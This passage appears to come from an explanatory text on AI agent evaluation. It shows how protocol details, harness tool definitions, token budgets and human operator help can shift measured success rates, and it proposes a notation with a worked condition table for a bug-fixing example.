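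A minor detail of the protocol can reverse a result. In one protocol that Yang and colleagues tested, a model wrote three answers to a programming problem and then chose one. Averaged over five models, this scored 8.6 points below a single attempt, partly because the model sometimes returned no usable choice. The researchers then rescored the same runs, keeping the first available answer when that happened. With this change, which required no extra compute, the protocol scored 3.6 points above a single attempt.

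Their list does not include human help. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a run that shows why it should. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning project and write a research paper. It generated 13 million tokens, and its harness compacted the context eight times. A human operator also sent it 57 messages. The operator was supposed to solve only operational problems and leave the research to the agent, but even operational help may determine whether a long run finishes.

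The following version adds *U*, for the help that people may give during the run. This letter is an addition and not part of Yang and colleagues' notation:

*A(M, π ; D, I, E, H, B, U)*.

For the agent with the price library, the full statement is:

| Condition | In the failing-test example |
|---|---|
| *M*, model | One named model and version with a fixed reasoning setting and a 200,000-token context window |
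| *π*, protocol | One attempt per run, with no choice among several answers |
| *D*, tasks | This one bug in the price library |
| *I*, information | The system prompt, the task, the library's files and the test results |
| *E*, environment | A fresh copy of the library with its 42 tests, and no internet access |
| *H*, harness | A loop with a shell and a submit tool, an automatic reply if the model calls no tool, and no compaction |
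| *B*, budget | 500,000 tokens of input and output, with cached tokens counted in full |
| *U*, human help | None: nobody approves actions, answers questions or gives hints |

The agent succeeded in four of the five invented attempts from the previous section, so the estimate of *A* is 80%. If an operator could mention the European prices, *U* would change and the test would estimate a different quantity.

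A change to the harness could have an even larger effect. Suppose the evaluator connects the agent to a catalog of tools it never uses, whose definitions take up 55,000 tokens. The 500,000-token budget would then last eight turns instead of 30. The fastest of the four successful attempts took about ten turns (60,000 tokens), so none of the four would finish within the budget and the success rate would fall from 80% to zero. If the evaluator then counted each cached token as a tenth of a token, the agent would have almost 50 turns and all four attempts could succeed again, although the model and the stated budget would be the same.
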